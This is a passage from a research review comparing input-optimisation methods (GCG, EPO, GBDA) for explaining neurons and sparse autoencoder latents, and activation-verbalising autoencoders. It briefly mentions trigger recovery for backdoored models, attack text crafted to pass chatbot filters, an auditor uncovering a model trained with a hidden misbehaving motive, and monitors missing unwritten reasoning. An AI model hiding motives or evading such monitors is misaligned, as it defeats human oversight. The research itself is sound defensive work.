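A gradient shortlist also misses some useful replacements. When the replacements came from the language model's own predictions, many of those that improved the result had the best gradient ranks, but another cluster had the worst. That cluster was mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which a gradient shortlist would almost never include. This is a good reason to draw some replacements from another source, as ADAPT does.

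On a set of mostly difficult latents, GCG did better in 62% of comparisons when it started from text written by a language model than from random tokens.

### Does EPO beat GCG?

EPO beats GCG on 92.4% of latents in ContextBench, but GCG beats EPO on 63.2% in the comparison by Cardoso and colleagues. Both comparisons used sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B, so the reversal is unlikely to reflect a real change in which method is better. The comparisons differ in what they count and in how much searching each method could do.

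| | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that count | Cross-entropy between 3 and 9 | All |
| GCG | One text at a time | Best of six separate texts |
| EPO | Eight texts in a shared pool | Six texts in a shared pool |
| More activating | EPO, 92.4% | GCG, 63.2% |

The fluency limit is the most obvious difference. GCG does not optimize for fluency, so most of its texts fall outside the limit, and for 22 of the 102 latents in ContextBench it produced no text within the limit. EPO optimizes partly for fluency, which does not improve its results when only the activation matters.

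The limit is only part of the explanation. When Graham and colleagues included texts of any fluency, GCG still averaged less, at 2.2 times the highest corpus activation against 3.3 times for EPO. Some of this gap is probably due to the number of texts, since their GCG follows a single text while EPO develops eight and can pass good changes between them. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG six separate times and reported the best result. They acknowledge that this favours GCG over EPO, whose six texts soon become small variations of one another.

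Which method does better also depends on the target. When Graham and colleagues maximised a latent's average activation over the whole text instead of its highest activation on one token, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even with the fluency limit. So EPO is the better choice for readable text that activates a latent strongly on one token, but several independent runs of GCG may be better when readability doesn't matter. To rank the methods in general, researchers would need to give both the same number of model runs and report the results with and without the fluency limit.

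### Is GCG better than Gumbel-softmax?

None of these three groups ran a Gumbel-softmax search for comparison. Thompson and colleagues mention its failure on BERT and move on to GCG. No published test seems to compare the two methods on the same unit inside a modern language model, so the preference for GCG is based mostly on GCG's successes and on a BERT experiment that may have left out the noise.

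The closest comparison involves a model's output. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-7B to love a certain animal and had it continue number sequences. They then searched for a prompt that makes the same model predict those numbers as well as possible. One method was GBDA, a 2021 Gumbel-softmax search that adjusts a distribution over tokens at each position. They ran it for 500 steps with ten samples per step.

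| Prompt | Cross-entropy of the numbers | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | – |
| Found by GCG | 0.470 | 4.0 |
| Found by GBDA | 0.452 | 2.2 |
| Original | 0.410 | – |

GBDA closed 63% of the gap between no prompt and the original prompt, compared with 47% for GCG, and took about half the time. It did better for all four animals. But the comparison put GCG at a disadvantage, because it chose the best of 512 candidates in each round by testing them on only four examples, while GBDA used 32 examples per step. With so few examples, the candidate GCG chose may often have scored best by chance.

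GBDA and GCG both produced gibberish, and neither named the animal in 20 runs each. Adding a fluency penalty made GBDA's prompts more natural, but the model then predicted the numbers worse than it did with no prompt. With GCG and a fluency penalty, the model still predicted slightly better than with no prompt, but this search had the advantage of starting from text that ordinary GCG had already found.

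A method that ignores the vocabulary during the search did best. Hu and colleagues optimised 128 free vectors in place of the prompt, then asked the model to repeat its prompt in words. They built up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that best predicted the numbers. The result named the animal in 18 of 20 runs and had a cross-entropy of 0.437. This avoids the nearest-token problem because the model turns the vectors into language. It is unclear whether this would work for a neuron. The model can repeat an instruction to love cats, but vectors that activate a neuron may not correspond to anything it can put into words.

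Other results are mixed. Skapars and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GCG was better than GBDA at finding triggers planted in a model. But when they tried to recover short random texts from a model's output, GCG recovered only 11.8% exactly, while their softmax search recovered 79.5% with similar limits on computing time. Given only 25 tokens of output text instead of the model's full scores for the next token, GCG recovered 1.7% and the softmax search 3.6%. Their search uses no Gumbel noise, and a real text is known to produce the target, which makes the problem easier for a relaxed search. Still, the result shows that a relaxed search can beat GCG by a wide margin on a modern type of model.

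Adding a Gumbel-softmax search to Cardoso and colleagues' comparison of 486 latents would test the method directly on units. At the 80 seconds per run they report, this would take one processor about eleven hours.

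## Does a text that excites a unit explain it?

A search returns a text and an activation. To turn these into an explanation of the unit, a researcher has to reason roughly as follows:

1. This text activates the unit strongly.
2. The inputs that activate a unit most strongly show what it usually responds to.
3. A reader can tell what those inputs have in common.

Running the model checks only the first of the three premises, and a better search method helps only with that one.

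Even a measured activation needs something to compare it with, because otherwise it is easy to mistake a failed search for a successful one. Cardoso and colleagues divide the activation by the highest one in a corpus, and also work out where the text would rank among the 15 most activating corpus passages. The fair comparison is with other text, not with arbitrary input vectors. The best word for a typical BERT neuron reaches only about 3% of the activation that an arbitrary vector can produce, but no text ever gives BERT such a vector.

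### The strongest inputs and the usual ones

Very high activations are rare, so the inputs that cause them may not be typical. Suppose that a unit has an activation of 10 on mentions of the Titanic, which occur once in a million tokens, and 4 on mentions of other ships, which occur a hundred times in a million. Other ships then account for 400/410, or 98%, of the unit's total activation. A search for the maximum returns the Titanic, so a reader could conclude that the unit responds to the Titanic and miss that it responds mostly to other ships.

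*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows that the inputs that activate a unit most can also change with the corpus. One example is neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top ones described events on particular dates, such as a Battle of Britain dogfight. In novels, the top sentences described people pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who saw the top sentences from only one corpus would have a convincing explanation of the neuron.

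To measure how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how the researchers had picked the sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Across four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

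The result for random directions is more troubling. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore poor evidence that training gave that neuron a role. The pattern changes between datasets because they occupy different regions of the activation space. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of the tested pairs of words and neurons showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

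A search over inputs isn't tied to any corpus, so it avoids this bias, but it has a worse one. In 62% of the comparisons between two datasets, the top ten activations from one were all higher than the top ten from the other, so a search for the highest activation would tend to find the stronger pattern and miss the weaker one. Starting the search from several kinds of text might help.

Cardoso and colleagues argue that searching for an input has firmer causal grounding than taking one from a corpus, because the search builds an input that causes the activation. They contrast this with correlational methods, which can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. But Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), whom they cite for this, warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that causal analyses can do the same. Even a unit in an untrained network has a text that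 activates it most, and that text does cause the activation. So it would be worth running the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If readers found equally good patterns in the resulting texts, the patterns found in the original model would be weak evidence of what it had learned.

### Do most neurons have one job?

If a unit responds to two unrelated things, its most activating text may show only one of them. The standard example is an image-model neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Examples like it persuaded many researchers to study sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons.

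In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread those examples. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

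On this account, many of the apparently separate roles are related. One neuron at first responded to the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", in which those two letters are never adjacent. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, the neuron had a single role all along, which readers failed to name. The example would then count against the third premise, not the second.

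According to the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings.

The 90% figure also can't be used to show that the strongest inputs reveal a unit's usual role, because it partly depends on assuming that they do. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how far into the weak activations one looks. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These are related to the Titanic, so one can still say the neuron has a single role, but "the Titanic" describes that role too narrowly.

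The estimate also does not contradict the results on BERT, because they concern different parts of a model. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the numbers a layer outputs, while Cammarata studied the hidden units inside a layer's MLP, the part that processes each position separately. An MLP applies a non-linear function to each hidden unit individually, which can lead training to align concepts with single units. Training is much less likely to favour the axes of a layer's output over random directions. Cammarata's encouraging estimate may therefore not apply to the BERT neurons that Bäuerle and Wexler, and Baeumel and colleagues, tried to explain.

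Other recent work on MLP neurons agrees with Cammarata's. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as sparse autoencoder latents are. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, concludes that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. But a neuron that is easy to describe may still explain very little of what a model does. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its predictions to stay almost the same. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

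### What the activation does

A unit's role in a model includes both what activates it and what its activation does to the output. Searching for inputs that excite the unit does not measure its effect on the output.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel writer is John, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". From the inputs alone, the neuron seems to have two unrelated meanings, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

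A search for this neuron's highest activation would probably miss both prompts. Neurons in this model multiply two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and this neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative. Maximising the activation would push it away from these negative values. Neurons of this type require separate searches for positive and negative activations.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Because this figure covers only single occasions, a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. The figure also doesn't measure how varied the inputs are.

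Reading top passages is useful in practice, at least in combination with other evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked neurons using their top passages, automated descriptions of them, and a readout of the words each neuron promotes. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

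### Can a reader name the pattern?

Texts from a search are often gibberish, so Cardoso and colleagues tested whether people could learn much from them, using 60 sparse autoencoder latents. Fifty came from late layers and deliberately included extra hard cases. The other ten were latents for which a search had produced higher activation than the corpus. For each latent, three raters, one of them an author of the paper, saw three texts in random order: one from GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty, and one from ADAPT. They rated each text from 1, for no discernible pattern, to 5, for an obvious pattern that matches the latent's corpus examples. Agreement between raters was moderate, at 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

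For GCG, texts with higher activations were easier to interpret. The correlation between activation and interpretability rating was 0.645, so activation accounts for about 42% of the variation in the ratings. Nearly all the texts that produced higher activations than the corpus texts were interpretable, whether or not they were gibberish. The ratings of texts with lower activations were less predictable.

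This is encouraging, but the raters had a much easier job than a researcher would. They had already seen the latent's top corpus passages and the authors' explanation, so they had to recognise a known pattern rather than work out an unknown one from a line of fragments. The scale also favoured agreement with the corpus, so a text that revealed something about the latent that the corpus did not show could not have got a 5, although finding such things is a main reason to run a search.

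### The dispute over fluency

The penalty did not significantly change the ratings. Cardoso and colleagues also tested whether it helps the search avoid dead ends. They tried four strengths from 0.3 to 9, and stronger penalties only lowered the activations. They argue that fluency matters in attacks on chatbots, where the text may have to get past a filter, but not in a search aimed at one latent.

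The only penalty strength tested with raters was 1.0. Activations tend to be higher in late layers, where most of these latents were, so that penalty may have been too small to change the texts much. ADAPT's texts did get significantly better ratings than GCG's. ADAPT applies a fluency penalty towards the end of its search, but it differs from GCG in so many other ways that the penalty may not have contributed to the better ratings.

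Graham and colleagues, by contrast, expect fluent texts to reveal more about how the model works, to be more general, and to be more likely to turn up when people use the model. Thompson and colleagues built EPO out of a similar concern that a search without a fluency penalty can reach high activations with text that is unreadable or unrelated to the unit's usual pattern.

The last of Graham and colleagues' reasons is the strongest. A string of fragments, however strongly it activates the unit, is little help in finding which realistic prompts will set off a dangerous behaviour. Whether fluent texts are more revealing is an empirical question that their human study doesn't answer. People's ratings of fluency agreed closely with cross-entropy, with a correlation of 0.94, but that only confirms that cross-entropy measures fluency. Graham and colleagues also acknowledge that an odd text can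 be informative. It might show that a latent that seems to stand for a concept responds strongly to a mere pattern of letters.

Neither group asked whether people who have read the texts can predict what the unit will do on new ones. The answer would decide whether the texts explain the unit.

### Evidence from images

In a vision experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people who had studied optimised images predicted a unit's response correctly 82% of the time, compared with 92% for people who had studied real images and 50% for guessing. The optimised images helped, but real images found by a simple search of a photo collection helped more.

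Geirhos and colleagues suggest this happens because an optimised image can reach the same unit by a different route, through other units in the intermediate layers. They also proved that feature visualisation can be a reliable guide only for a very small class of functions. The intuition is that two units can have the same highest point and differ everywhere else, so someone who has seen only that point can't tell them apart.

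The image results may not apply to text, because a search over tokens can't add the fine noise that fills an unconstrained image. In the closest equivalent test for text, by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, a language model was the reader, and corpus examples again did better than text found by search.

### Translating activations into words

Other methods have a language model describe an activation in words, so the reader doesn't have to guess what it means. *LatentQA* trained a model to answer open-ended questions about activations, using a dataset of activations with questions and answers. This requires examples with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement.

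Their autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation vector h in place of a token's embedding and writes an explanation of a few hundred tokens. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces a vector ĥ. Training then reduces the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

Activation matching uses the same squared distance, but it requires a text that makes the model itself produce the target activation. Here the text only has to let the reconstructor recover that activation.

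They report the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction recovers. Always guessing the average activation gives zero, and a perfect copy gives one. Training both models first on ordinary summaries of the text that preceded each activation brought the share to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "cats" for every activation about money and "money" for every activation about cats, and the reconstructor learned the same swap. Reconstruction would be perfect even though every explanation was false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general objection that the test measures whether an explanation has enough information to identify the activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly.

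The early practice on summaries makes a complete swap unlikely, but smaller errors are common. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser might name a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so the training favours true claims to some extent, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

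They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026), a study of open models, found that unsupported details increased. Chen traces part of the problem to the reward, which depends only on a single reconstructed point. For example, one explanation might fit activations of 4 and 6 equally often, while another fits 5 three-quarters of the time and 3 and 7 an eighth of the time each. The best single guess for both is 5, with an average squared error of 1, so both explanations get the same reward. Chen's alternative models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation. It kept the gains in usefulness and curbed the growth in unsupported details.

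*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026) judges each claim in an explanation separately instead of relying on the reconstruction. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) turn the activation back into an approximation of the source text, then have a separate model answer questions about that approximation. Their method beat the strongest earlier one by up to 17.1 percentage points at recovering the gist of the source and by up to 9.3 points at recovering details. People can also inspect the approximate text.

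Although the explanations contain errors, they have led researchers to things they could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, so researchers searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the responses. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time without them.

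By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work with nearer-term results. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives one reason: as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, monitors that read only their words may miss more, which makes inspecting activations directly more urgent. One way to do this is to translate activations into text. This takes a lot of compute because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, and Anthropic considers it impractical for every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training. The explanations can also be wrong, so Anthropic's researchers try to confirm them by other methods before fully trusting them.

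### A text to test or a description to read

A text found by search comes with a measurement of the unit's activation that anyone can repeat. Researchers can also replace one word and run the model again to see whether that word mattered. Testing a description is less direct, because a neuron that responds to horse races may not respond to the phrase "text about horse races". Researchers first have to use the description to predict which passages should activate the neuron and which similar passages should not.

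A description can include information that no exciting text would show. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written that rhyme. To test the explanation, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", edited related words to match, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then replaced "rabbit" in about half of its attempts, most often with "mouse" or "house". Interventions like this can test a description, but a failure could be due to the description, the reconstructor or the choice of layer.

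A verbaliser describes one activation at one position, which reflects many units, while a search concerns one unit across all possible inputs. The direction of a single unit is also unlike the natural activations a verbaliser learned from, so the verbaliser's description of it might not be sensible.

A search can still be useful for finding exceptions to an existing description of a unit. If the description is "the Titanic" and a search finds a text about airships that activates the unit more than texts about the Titanic do, the description is wrong or incomplete, even if nobody has a better one yet.
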